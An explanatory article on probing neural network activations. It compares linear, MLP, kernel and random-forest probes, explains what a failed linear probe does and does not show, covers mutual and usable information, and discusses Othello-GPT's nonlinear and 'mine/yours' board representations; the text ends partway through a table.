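# Linear and nonlinear probes for the same concept: whether the choice of probe changes what is found in a neural network

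## What a probe is and how the four probe families work

A probe is a small model that predicts a property of an input from the numbers a neural network computes while processing that input. Researchers train the probe and leave the network unchanged. If the probe predicts well on examples outside its training data, they conclude that the network's internal state carries information about the property. Researchers usually use a linear probe, which can only multiply each number by a weight and add the results. A small neural network, a kernel method or a random forest can also serve as a probe, but these might not lead to the same conclusions.

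A probe might test whether a language model's internal state at the word "dogs" shows that the word is plural. Most current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a vector of numbers for each token, called the token's activation. BERT Base, an early and much-studied model, has 12 layers and activations of 768 numbers. Each layer adds an update to the vector it received. Researchers usually probe the resulting running sum, called the residual stream.

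Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, ran this kind of test on 25 models. Their English data contained 54,816 words labeled for inflection (singular, plural, past tense, comparative and so on), including 19,830 singular and 7,281 plural nouns. They ran each sentence through the model, saved the activation at the target word from every layer, and fitted a separate probe for each layer. If the model had split a word into pieces, they used the activation at the last piece. Plotting the probes' scores by layer gives the layer profile. Researchers use this profile to infer where in the model a property is represented.

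They also divided the words into three parts. They used the training part to fit the probe's weights, the validation part to choose its settings and the test part to measure its reported score. Separate test data matters because activations have so many dimensions. Given 500 words and 768 numbers for each, a linear probe can almost always fit any labels, even random ones. Even with a test set, the probe may have memorised words such as "dogs" that appear in both the training and test data. The standard check is selectivity, which is the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on arbitrary labels fixed for each word type.

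### How researchers score a probe

Accuracy is the share of test examples that the probe labels correctly. Averaged over the layers of BERT Base, Li and Subramani's linear probes labelled 98.3% of plural words and 97.1% of singular words correctly. Accuracy should be compared with a baseline. For example, labelling every one of their English nouns "singular" would be correct 73% of the time.

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, gets around this. It is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen plural a higher score than a randomly chosen singular, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. It needs no cut-off between "yes" and "no", and the proportions of the classes do not move it. It can also flatter a probe. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark of artificial activations, linear probes reached a mean AUC of 0.9999 but a mean F1 of 0.974. (F1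 combines the share of the probe's "yes" answers that are right with the share of true cases it catches.)

For a property that is a number, such as loudness, the usual score is R²:

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

Here yᵢ is the true value, ŷᵢ the prediction and ȳ the mean of the true values. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the mean scores 0. Negative scores are not rare. In *Probing Low-Level Acoustic Attribute Encoding in CLAP Audio Embeddings*, Martel, Hennessy-Priest and Cho (2026) tried to predict the spectral centroid of music recordings (roughly, how bright they sound) from an audio model's embeddings. On one dataset, their linear probe scored −0.06 and a small neural network scored 0.84.

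### Ridge and logistic regression

A ridge probe is least-squares regression with a penalty on large weights. Stack the training activations as the rows of a matrix X. Write the labels as a matrix Y with one column per class, with a 1 in the column of the correct class and 0 elsewhere. For a new activation x the probe computes xW, one score per class, and the highest score wins. Fitting means finding the W that minimises

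‖Y − XW‖² + λ‖W‖²

and setting the derivative to zero gives the answer in one step:

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY

Here I is the identity matrix and λ is a positive number that the researcher picks; Li and Subramani used 0.01. Without λ, the inverse does not exist when there are fewer examples than coordinates, as is common in probing. A larger λ shrinks the weights and can also change their direction, which matters when someone edits activations along it.

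With two classes, ridge divides activation space with one flat cut. This assumes that the evidence for "plural" grows at a constant rate along a single direction, wherever in the space one starts, so ridge cannot fit a curved boundary. If the plural words formed a ball surrounded by singular words, no flat cut would separate them, however much data the researcher collected.

Logistic regression is the usual linear alternative when the labels are categories. It turns the weighted sum into a probability,

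p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

and chooses w and b to minimise the cross-entropy, the average of −log of the probability that the probe gives to the correct label, usually with the same kind of penalty on w. The boundary is flat, as with ridge, but the fit treats easy examples differently. Squared error punishes a ridge probe for scoring an obvious plural at 3 when the label is 1, while logistic regression has no objection to being very sure and right. There is no closed formula for w. The objective has no false minima, though, so any decent optimiser gets there. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) takes logistic regression as one of its baseline probes, beside nearest neighbours, boosted trees, a neural network and regression on principal components, and tries ten settings of each.

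### The MLP probe

An MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a plain feed-forward neural network. As a probe it usually has one hidden layer. Li and Subramani's version computes

ŷ = softmax(ReLU(xW₁)W₂)

W₁ turns the activation into 64 weighted sums. ReLU sets the negative sums to zero, W₂ combines the results into one score per class, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. ReLU bends the boundary because each hidden unit contributes nothing on one side of a flat cut and an amount that grows with distance from the cut on the other. Together, many such units can approximate a curved boundary.

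Given enough hidden units, a network of this form can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as one likes. This doesn't guarantee that training will find the right weights from a few thousand examples. No formula gives the fitted weights, so the researcher starts from random ones and improves them by gradient descent. Li and Subramani stop when the loss on the validation data no longer falls. Different random starts give different probes, so Martel and colleagues average over ten.

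The term "MLP probe" also covers networks of different sizes. Li and Subramani use 64 hidden units. *Frozen but Not Always Accessible* (2026), which studies models of DNA sequences, uses logistic regression, a support vector machine (a classifier that can use the same kernel as the kernel probe, but with a different loss), and an MLP with two hidden layers of 512 and 256 units. The gap between linear and MLP probes in one paper may therefore not be comparable with the gap in another.

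### The kernel probe

Kernel ridge regression follows from ridge by a change of viewpoint. The ridge solution can also take the form of a sum over training examples: the prediction for a new activation x is Σⱼ αⱼ(x·xⱼ), where each training activation xⱼ counts in proportion to its dot product with x. A kernel probe keeps the sum and replaces the dot product with another measure of similarity. The common choice is the Gaussian kernel, also called the radial basis function or RBF kernel:

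k(x, xⱼ) = exp(−γ‖x − xⱼ‖²)

It equals 1 when two activations coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a speed set by γ. The prediction is ŷ = Σⱼ αⱼ k(x, xⱼ). To find the coefficients, the researcher computes the similarity of every pair of training examples, puts them in a matrix K, and solves

(K + λI)α = y

Kernel ridge regression has a direct solution, as ridge regression does, but the computation grows with the cube of the number of examples. Martel and colleagues therefore cap the fit at 10,000 examples. *Differentiable Kernel Ridge Regression for Deep Learning Pipelines* (Mercier and Santin, 2026) avoids the large computation by solving a small system on the nearest neighbours of each new point.

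The Gaussian kernel can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region, given enough data, but it is strongly biased towards smooth ones. Karvonen and Oates (2026), in *Why not to use the Gaussian kernel*, point out that using it assumes a function so smooth that its values near any one point determine its values everywhere, which they think is rarely true. The kernel also makes K nearly impossible to invert. For 21 evenly spaced points on a line, they put K's condition number, which measures how far rounding errors can grow, above 10²⁴, while ordinary computer arithmetic can handle only somewhere between 10¹⁶ and 10²⁰. Activations with hundreds of coordinates usually lie much further apart than points on a short line, so a kernel probe is unlikely to produce condition numbers that high. Karvonen and Oates also object that the kernel understates uncertainty, but this hardly affects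 probes, since researchers score only the predictions. The choice of λ and γ still matters. If γ is too large, every example resembles only itself and the probe memorises its training data.

### The forest probe

A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees. To grow one tree, the algorithm draws a random sample of the training examples and splits it using the coordinate and threshold that best separate the labels, such as "coordinate 212 is above 0.8". For each split, it searches only a random subset of the coordinates. It then splits each resulting group the same way until the groups are small or contain only one label. A new activation follows the splits to one final group, called a leaf, and the tree predicts the average label in that leaf.

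Each split in a tree uses one coordinate, so each leaf is a box with sides parallel to the axes, and the tree's boundary is a staircase. This works well for a property that switches on when one coordinate crosses a threshold, or when two do so together, but poorly for a slanted boundary. If the true boundary is the diagonal of a unit square, a staircase of ten steps mislabels at least 2.5% of the area, and halving that error takes twice as many steps. Averaging over trees smooths the staircase somewhat, but a direction in a language model may draw on hundreds of coordinates, each of which gives very little information alone.

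O'Reilly (2024) proves this for a simplified case in *Statistical Advantages of Oblique Randomized Decision Trees and Forests*. She studies targets that depend on the input only through a few linear combinations of its coordinates. She shows that Mondrian trees, which split on one coordinate at a time, cannot in general learn such targets at the best possible rate, however the coordinates are weighted. Mondrian trees place their splits at random without using the labels, so the theorem does not strictly cover the forests that people use as probes, though those forests also divide the input space into boxes with sides parallel to the coordinate axes.

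Statisticians have long known about the weakness and have built forests that split on combinations of coordinates. *Jacobian Aligned Random Forests* (2025) traces this idea back to Breiman's 2001 work. *Sparse Projection Oblique Randomer Forests* (2015) describes another remedy, rotating the data at random before growing each tree.

That remedy works because a rotation changes what an ordinary forest finds. Applying the same rotation to every activation preserves all distances and angles, so no information is lost. A ridge probe's predictions stay identical because its weights rotate too, and a Gaussian kernel probe's stay identical because they depend only on distances. An MLP can absorb the rotation into W₁, apart from some training noise. But an ordinary forest splits on one coordinate at a time, so a property that took one split before the rotation may take hundreds after it. Nothing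 in the design of the residual stream makes individual coordinates correspond to meaningful properties, so a poor forest score may reflect the choice of axes rather than missing information.

Forests, however, handle rescaling better than kernels, because their thresholds scale with the activations. Li and Subramani found activations as large as 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, against 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. One coordinate that large can dominate every distance a Gaussian kernel computes, so researchers who use kernels tend to standardise or normalise the activations first.

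### Why the four families are not a ladder

The four probe families cannot be ranked from weak to strong with ridge at the bottom, because a richer family does not always contain all the functions of a poorer one. A richer probe is therefore not always a more thorough search. Forests, for example, predict a constant value within each of a finite number of boxes, so they cannot exactly reproduce the sloped linear functions that ridge can represent.

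The Gaussian kernel probe also cannot represent a linear probe exactly. *Determinantal Point Processes Implicitly Regularize Semi-parametric Regression Problems* (2020) restates a theorem that the kernel's function space contains no non-zero polynomial, not even a constant, so it excludes the linear functions that ridge fits. *Reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces, polynomials and the classical moment problems* (2021) extends the result to a much larger class of kernels. In practice, the kernel probe can closely approximate a linear function where it has data by adding up many bumps. Away from the data, the bumps die out and its prediction approaches zero, while a linear probe's prediction continues along the same slope.

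The MLP comes closest to containing the linear probe. Two hidden units can reproduce any single linear score exactly, because w·x = ReLU(w·x) − ReLU(−w·x), so 64 units are more than enough for singular against plural. But they are too few to reproduce every linear probe when there are thousands of classes, because the MLP must compute all the class scores from 64 numbers. This limit applies when Li and Subramani also predict each word's lemma, its dictionary form. With 5,000 classes and activations of 2,304 numbers, the supposedly simpler ridge probe is larger, with about 11.5 million weights compared with fewer than half a million for their MLP.

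A nonlinear probe sometimes scores lower than a linear one. On the last layer of Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with activations of that width, Li and Subramani's linear probe found the right lemma for 72.8% of words and their MLP for 50.6%. On the last layer of BERT Base, the linear probe scored 50.7% and the MLP 62.9%. The MLP's narrow hidden layer could plausibly explain the Gemma result, but so could poor training. Martel and colleagues describe their kernel probe as an approximate ceiling for nonlinear probes, but it scored an R² of 0.75 when predicting reverberation time on a set of 150 songs, below the linear probe's 0.77.

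### The linear representation hypothesis

Most researchers use linear probes despite their limits, partly because they believe the linear representation hypothesis. In the 2022 wording of Elhage and colleagues, this hypothesis holds that neural networks "represent input features as directions in activation space". Its best-known precursor is a 2013 finding that the step from "king" to "queen" in word vectors is roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman". If plurality is a direction in this sense, a linear probe is the right tool, and a nonlinear one only adds sources of error.

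Researchers use the linear representation hypothesis to make stronger or weaker claims. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong form, in which all the features a network uses are directions, from a weak form, in which some are. The strong form has counterexamples, such as the circle in which some language models arrange the days of the week. The weak form is nearly impossible to refute, because some features could be directions even if others are not.

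Even when the seven days lie on a circle, a linear classifier can identify the day, because a flat cut can separate any one day from the other six. But a linear probe can't recover the day's number, from 1 to 7, as a single steadily rising score. Whether a property counts as linear therefore depends partly on how the researcher writes the label.

Lee and colleagues propose replacing the slogan with a local claim. For a given model, layer, property and set of data, the property is linearly represented if some linear map predicts it with an error below a stated tolerance. A linear probe measures something close to this. They distinguish this claim from the claim that the network uses the representation to produce its output, which no probe score can establish. They also count 612 papers that use the term by December 2025, up from 16 two years earlier, and find that many assume the hypothesis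 to justify linear tools without testing it.

An older argument for linear probes holds even if networks store much of what they compute nonlinearly. A probe with enough capacity might learn the task itself, so its success would reveal little about the network. Hewitt and Manning, who recovered the shape of sentence parse trees from activations in 2019, kept their probe linear to stop it from learning to parse. But a linear probe misses information that is stored nonlinearly, and its user can't distinguish this from the information being absent.

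Linear probes also became common because they are convenient. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) credits the linear probe to Alain and Bengio in 2016. Its simplest baseline uses a single weight vector and averages the score over all the tokens of a text. Such a probe takes almost no compute to run, and its weight vector is a direction that researchers can inspect or add back into the model. It is also often nearly as accurate as a nonlinear probe. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) replaced logistic regression with a 128-unit MLP to judge whether medical statements were true. The mean AUC on held-out facts rose by 0.037, and the gain exceeded the confidence intervals in only one of 16 combinations of model and writing style.

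An average like that can hide cases where the choice of probe matters, and there are three questions to check. The first is whether a linear probe that finds nothing shows that the concept is absent, or only that a linear boundary can't separate it. The second is whether another probe family would have located the concept at a different layer. The third applies to any probe that predicts well, which may have found the directions that carry the concept in the network or only directions that correlate with it.

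## What follows when a linear probe finds nothing

Researchers sometimes treat a failed linear probe as evidence that a network has lost information. Malik, Devan and Mehra (2026), in *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models*, converted a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, so that each weight in its linear layers could take only three values. The converted model did badly on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions, and at first answered "A" 98.6% of the time. Its activations might still have contained the right answers, with only the output stage broken. To find out, Malik and colleagues trained a linear probe on 8,000 questions to pick the right option from the final layer's activations, then tested it on 14,042. The probe scored 43.76% on the original model and 26.19% on the converted one, where guessing scores 25%. They concluded that the specialist knowledge was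 mostly gone.

In initial tests on artificial activations, the probe scored 100% when the answer lay along linear directions and about chance when the answer was absent. These tests did not include activations that encode the answer nonlinearly, on which a linear probe could also score near chance.

A low score shows only that one family of probes could extract little about the concept from one set of labelled examples. Calling the concept "absent" is a stronger claim, and it could mean three things. The activations may carry no information about the concept, in which case no probe could beat guessing. They may carry the information in a form that the chosen family can't detect, though the network may still use it. Or the network may not use the information, even if a linear probe finds it easily. A probe can also fail because it has too little data, and *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes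 Fail?* (2026) derives a threshold for when such a null result is informative.

### Concepts that a linear probe cannot read

Suppose that a network stores how positive a film review is along one axis, and that the coordinate z on this axis follows a standard normal distribution. The researcher wants to know whether the review is opinionated at all, in either direction. Let the label y be 1 when |z| > 0.674 and 0 otherwise, which puts about half the reviews in each class. Positive and negative values of z cancel, so

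Cov(z, y) = E[zy] − E[z]E[y] = 0

Half of the opinionated reviews have a higher z than every lukewarm review and half have a lower z, so ranking the reviews by z gives an AUC of 0.5. A threshold on z² at about 0.455 labels every review correctly. An MLP needs only two hidden units to compute |z|, because ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z) = |z|. A decision tree needs two splits if z is one of the coordinates.

Accuracy is slightly less straightforward than AUC here, because a cut at z = 0.674 labels 75% of the reviews correctly, missing only the opinionated ones on the negative side. But ridge and logistic regression minimise a convex loss rather than maximising accuracy, and the best linear solution under such a loss ignores z and gives every review the same score.

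*LEACE* (2023), a paper about erasing concepts from activations, proves that no linear predictor can beat a constant under any convex loss if and only if every class has the same mean activation. This condition is equivalent to every coordinate having zero covariance with the label. Equal means are sufficient because, when the loss is convex, a linear probe's average loss over a class is at least its loss at the class's mean activation. If all the classes share one mean, this lower bound is the loss of a probe that gives the same output for every example, so no linear probe can do better than a constant.

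When a perfectly fitted linear probe finds nothing at all, the result shows only that the classes have equal averages. They may still differ in spread, or in how two coordinates vary together. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds that when the means are equal, a fully fitted logistic probe has an AUC of exactly 0.5 on its training data, but some other linear score may still rank the classes better than chance.

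The exclusive-or is the standard example with two coordinates. Let a and b each be −1 or 1, with all four combinations equally common, and let the label be 1 when they differ. Both classes average to the origin, so no straight line separates them, and the best line classifies only three of the four points correctly. The sign of the product ab classifies all four correctly. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, placed a task of this kind in a 64-dimensional space. Their linear probe had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the two classes) of 0.501. A quadratic probe, which can also weight squares and products of coordinates, had 1.000.

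A quadratic probe can miss patterns too. Lee and Kondor also tested labels that alternate around a circle, switching 2N times per circuit. A polynomial of degree N − 1 can change sign at most 2N − 2 times on a circle, so it can't fit these labels. For every N from 2 to 8, probes of degree N − 1 stayed at chance and probes of degree N scored between 0.985 and 0.995. Raising the degree quickly increases the number of coefficients. On BERT Base's 768 coordinates, a linear probe has 769 coefficients per output and a full quadratic probe has 296,065.

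A linear probe may be able to find the exclusive-or of two features in a trained network, even though it cannot compute it from the two features alone. *Compressed Computation* (2025) discusses evidence that models often represent the exclusive-or along a direction of its own. In the toy network the paper analyses, however, reading the exclusive-or takes weights about 2.4 times as large overall as reading one of the original features, so a ridge probe with a heavy penalty on large weights could miss it.

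A linear probe can also miss a concept because of the examples it is trained on. He et al. studied chest X-rays, where patients with a collapsed lung are more likely to have a chest tube. In an invented example, half the patients have a collapsed lung, and 80% of those patients and 20% of the others have a tube. Only one direction in the activations differs with either. A patient with neither scores 0 on it, a tube adds 3, and a collapsed lung subtracts 5. Patients with and without tubes then both average −1, so a linear probe for tubes trained on everyone finds nothing. A probe trained only on patients with a collapsed lung perfectly separates those with tubes from those without. He et al. found a similar pattern in real X-ray activations. After using LEACE to remove the difference in means between patients with and without tubes, they could still detect tubes among patients with the same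 diagnosis.

All of these examples depend on an exact cancellation. In unedited activations, the classes will rarely cancel exactly, and a linear probe can use any remaining difference in their means. With plenty of data, a weak linear score is probably a more common sign of a nonlinear code than a complete failure.

### Mutual information and usable information

Information theory separates missing information from information that a probe can't read. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, describe probing as an attempt to estimate the mutual information between a label T and an activation R:

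I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the activation, measured in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The mutual information is zero only when the activation and the label are independent, which is the strictest sense of "absent". Nobody can calculate H(T | R) directly for a real network. A probe q gives an estimate, its cross-entropy H_q(T | R), and in expectation this can never fall below the true value. So

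I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

In the film review example, the label has 1 bit of uncertainty, and the best linear probe removes none of it. The inequality therefore gives a lower bound of 0 on the mutual information, which is correct but useless because the true value is 1 bit.

Pimentel and colleagues therefore recommend using the most accurate probe available, however complex. For each estimate, they trained 50 MLPs and kept the one that did best on validation data. They predicted parts of speech in 11 languages from multilingual BERT and, for comparison, from fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every sentence.

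Even these probes fell short. The data-processing inequality says that no computation on R can add information about T:

I(T; f(R)) ≤ I(T; R)

Pimentel and colleagues assume that every BERT activation is unique, which means an activation determines which word it came from, and the word determines its fastText vector. BERT therefore can't hold less information about the part of speech than fastText does. In five of the languages, the probes still extracted clearly less of this information from BERT. For Turkish, they left 0.36 bits of uncertainty with BERT and 0.23 with fastText. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the limited training data, so a low score can understate the information even when the probe is an MLP.

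Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, build the probe family into the definition. For a family V, the usable information is

I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R)

where H_V(T | R) is the lowest cross-entropy that any member of V can reach with the activation, and H_V(T) is the lowest that any member can reach without it. If V contains every possible function, this equals the mutual information. If V contains linear functions with Gaussian errors of fixed size, it equals R² times the variance of the label, up to the choice of units. The usual score of a linear regression probe is thus already a measure of usable information.

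Unlike mutual information, usable information can grow through computation. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which contains all the information in the plain text but is useless to a reader who can't decrypt it. Decrypting the message adds a lot of usable information but no mutual information. Similarly, if a layer computed z² from z for the film reviews, the linearly usable information would rise from 0 bits to 1, while the mutual information stayed at 1. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) also notes that a highly nonlinear code can have a lot of mutual information but little usable information.

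When a linear probe fails despite having enough data, it shows that the network's activations contain almost no linearly usable information about the concept for those examples. The mutual information between the activations and the concept could still be high.

### Why "the information is present" says so little

Switching to a much richer probe creates the opposite difficulty. If every sentence produces a unique set of activations, someone with unlimited computing power could recover the sentence from them and work out anything the sentence determines. Pimentel and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, BERT's activations contain exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence itself. They note that this makes searching for grammar in the activations look rather pointless, since the answer is already known.

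Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove the assumption for models that read from left to right and predict the next token. They show that activations depend smoothly on the model's weights, in a strong mathematical sense, so two given prompts produce the same activation either for all weights or only for a set of weights with probability zero. They rule out the first case by constructing weights that give the two prompts different activations. They then show that gradient descent can't move randomly chosen weights into the probability-zero set. In billions of comparisons on six language models, they found no two prompts with the same activation at the last token.

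They also wrote an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt from one layer's activations. At each position, it tries tokens from the vocabulary until one reproduces the observed activation. The algorithm needs the activations at every position, and they leave the harder problem of recovering the prompt from the last position's activation alone to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) similarly describes the difficulty as computational, because the theorem already guarantees a single right answer.

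MMLU shows how little "the information is present" can mean. The text of a question settles which option is right, so activations that preserve the text also settle it. A probe with an encyclopaedia inside could read the question back out of the activations and look up the answer. It would score well even if the language model had never learned the fact. (The theorem doesn't strictly cover the model that Malik and colleagues converted, since rounding the weights can make prompts collide, but its activations very likely still tell most questions apart.)

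Lee and Kondor give a smaller example of a probe that computes the answer itself. They trained 30 linear probes on the activations of subjects and verbs, then used their scores to predict whether a subject and a verb agreed in number. On Pythia-160m, a linear combination of the scores reached an AUC of 0.740, and a probe that could also multiply two weighted sums reached 0.930. The subjects and verbs came from different sentences, so the network had never processed the two words together, and the probe had to compute whether they agreed from the number of each word.

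A probe can find nothing because the activations lack the information. In a left-to-right model, the activation at a word depends only on the text up to that word, so it contains no information about the rest except what the beginning makes predictable. But when the text already processed determines the label, as it often does in probing studies, the activations contain the information almost by definition. A researcher who wants to describe the network then needs a narrower claim, for example that it stores the concept in a form its later layers could use. Researchers disagree about how to separate the network's contribution from the probe's, and much of the debate is about control tasks.

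### How much a failed probe should change one's mind

A null result can be evidence that a concept is absent without being conclusive. Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how strong that evidence is, as illustrated here with invented numbers. Suppose the prior probability that a concept is present is 0.5, where "present" means that the network represents it in some form its later layers could read. Suppose also that a linear probe detects 95% of the concepts the network represents linearly but only 5% of those it represents nonlinearly, and gives false positives for 5% of absent concepts.

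If 90% of represented concepts are linear, the probability that the probe fails on a concept that is present is

0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.14

The probability that it fails on an absent one is 0.95. After a failure, the probability that the concept is present is therefore

(0.5 × 0.14) / (0.5 × 0.14 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.13

If only half of represented concepts are linear, the first figure rises from 0.14 to 0.5 and the answer becomes about 0.34. The table adds the extreme cases and a second column for someone who was already 90% sure the concept was present.

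| Share of represented concepts that are linear | Probability of presence after a failure, starting from 0.5 | Starting from 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| 90% | 0.13 | 0.57 |
| 50% | 0.34 | 0.83 |
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The second column fits cases where the network's behaviour already suggests that it has the concept. In an example mentioned by Lee and colleagues, linear maps could connect a country to its capital in models' activations but did poorly at connecting a company to its CEO, even though the models had learned both relations well. It would have been a mistake to conclude from the linear result that the models hadn't learned who ran the companies.

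A linear probe's failure is also weaker evidence that a concept is absent when data is scarce. Suppose the concept starts with a 0.5 probability of being present, and 90% of concepts are linear. If a shortage of data cut the detection rate for linear concepts from 95% to 50%, a failure would lower the probability of presence only to 0.36.

Nobody knows what share of concepts neural networks represent linearly. Lee and colleagues compiled a table of findings with 12 entries for linear representations and five for circles, spirals and other nonlinear shapes. But researchers mostly search with linear tools, which are better at finding linear representations, so a count like this probably overstates the linear share.

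### Whether the network could use what the probe missed

The best reason to think the share is high is that transformers use linear maps to read their own activations. Attention copies information from one token to another by multiplying activations by a matrix. At the end of the network, another matrix, the unembedding, turns the last activation into a score for each possible next token. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) prove that any feature such a map decodes must lie in a subspace that stays the same in every context. If transformers had no other way to read activations, a code that no linear probe could read would be useless to the network too.

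The theorem applies only to features that a linear map can decode, because Saurez and colleagues make this part of their definition. It doesn't establish how many of a network's features are linearly decodable. In their own experiment, they trained a two-layer transformer to do division modulo 97, with an MLP in place of the usual linear output. The network got about 95% of the validation problems right, while a linear probe on the same activations got about 20%. With some random starts, the network arranged the numbers in a circular pattern, and in those runs the linear probe succeeded as well.

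Guessing among 97 answers would score about 1%, so even here the linear probe found something, though it missed most of what the network was using. Saurez and colleagues take the result as support for the view that linear outputs push networks towards linear codes. The experiment is reasonable evidence for this, though it covers only one small task.

Ordinary transformers can also read activations nonlinearly. The feed-forward block in each layer multiplies the activation by a matrix and then applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU. Two of its neurons could compute |z| just as the two hidden units of an MLP probe do. Each neuron reads the activation linearly before applying the nonlinear function, but together they recover a concept on which a linear probe has an AUC of 0.5. Attention also uses products of two activations to determine which tokens to read from, and the exclusive-or requires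 a product. According to *LEACE*, the failure of a probe family shows that a network can't use a concept only if the family is expressive enough relative to the network. Linear probes don't meet that condition at a layer followed by more feed-forward blocks. They come much closer at the final layer, where little more than the unembedding remains.

A sceptic could defend the inference by defining "represent" more strictly. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) considers this view for a network trained on moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes at first read the state of the board poorly, and a sceptic might say that a network with a nonlinear code for the board doesn't really represent it. People can use the word this way, but then a failed linear probe shows only that the code isn't linear, and the network may still depend on that code to choose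 its moves. In the Othello case even that conclusion was premature, because linear probes succeeded once researchers labelled pieces as the current player's or the opponent's instead of black or white.

Pimentel and colleagues argue that a weak linear score shows only how accessible the information is, not that it is absent, and Lee and colleagues agree. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in small models such as Llama-3-8B, linear classifiers best distinguish true statements from false ones in the middle layers and do worse in later layers. The paper leaves open whether the information has been lost by then or is no longer linearly separable.

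By these standards, Malik and colleagues' result is better evidence than most null results. The same probe, trained on the same number of questions, found answers in the original model, so there was probably enough data, and a linear code existed before the conversion. Their main question was whether repairing the model's output stage would bring the answers back. They probed the final layer, where that stage is linear, so the repair is unlikely to work. Some of the knowledge may still survive in earlier layers, or in a form that only a nonlinear probe would detect. Linear probes on the earlier layers and an MLP probe on the final one would be an easy way to check.

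## Tests where the property is known to be present

When a linear probe fails to find a concept, it is usually unclear whether the network lacks the concept or the probe missed it. Linear probes failed, for different reasons, on three networks where other evidence shows the concept was present: a transformer that plays a board game, a text classifier from a puzzle contest, and a model that turns sound recordings into vectors.

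### Othello-GPT and the colour of a disc

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million random legal games. It had eight layers and activations of 512 numbers. It was given only the list of moves so far, not the board or the rules.

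After training, the network's top choice for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because the error rate was still 0.02% when Li and colleagues left every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves out of training. Whether a move is legal depends on where the discs are, so the network very likely tracks the board in some form.

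To find out, they trained linear and MLP probes to label each square black, white or empty. Always answering "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time. The linear probes were wrong 20.4% of the time at the best layer and 23.1% at the last. On a network with random weights, their error was between 26.7% and 28.9%, so training the network had hardly improved their accuracy. The MLP probes' error fell from 11.3% after layer 1 to 1.7% after layer 7. On the random network it stayed between 25.4% and 26.4%, so the MLP probes were probably not computing the board themselves from traces of the moves.

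A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of each disc at random would be wrong on half of the 47% of squares that hold a disc, or 23.5% of all squares. The linear probes, with an error of 20%, did only slightly better. This suggests that they detected where the discs were, which even a random network partly preserves from the list of moves, but detected almost nothing about their colour.

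Li and colleagues also tested whether the network uses what the MLP probes found. They took an activation x from the middle of a game and changed it until the probe reported a different colour for one square, by repeating the step

x ← x − α ∂L/∂x

Here L is the cross-entropy between the probe's answer and the target board, and α sets the step size. Editing one layer wasn't enough, because later layers also use activations that the edit hadn't changed. So they repeated the edit at every layer from the fourth to the last, and compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Over 1,000 positions, the average number of errors was 2.68 without the edit and 0.12 with it. On another 1,000 positions, which no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

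The network evidently represented the board, and it used this representation to choose moves. Li and colleagues concluded that the representation "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way".

### Why "mine" and "yours" worked

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same network using different labels. They labelled a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. With these labels, a linear probe correctly classified up to 99.6% of squares in 1,000 held-out games. The table shows the percentage of squares that each probe got wrong.

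| After layer | Linear, black/white (Li and colleagues) | MLP, black/white (Li and colleagues) | Linear, mine/yours (Nanda and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.9 | 11.3 | 9.1 |
| 2 | 20.5 | 7.5 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 20.4 | 4.8 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 20.6 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 21.1 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 21.6 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| 7 | 22.2 | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| 8 | 23.1 | 4.6 | 0.5 |

The alignment of the last column is inferred. Nanda and colleagues number their columns from 0, and column 0 is more likely the output of layer 1 than its input. Their notation makes it the input, but at that point their probe could tell empty squares from occupied ones only 76.8% of the time, so it can't have labelled 90.9% of squares correctly as mine, yours or empty.

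The relabelling works because colour is an exclusive-or of two things that the network stores separately. Let t be 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. For a square with a disc on it, let c be 1 if the disc is black and −1 if it is white, and let m be 1 if the disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours". There are four combinations:

| Disc | Player to move | c | t | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
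| Black | Black | 1 | 1 | 1 (mine) |
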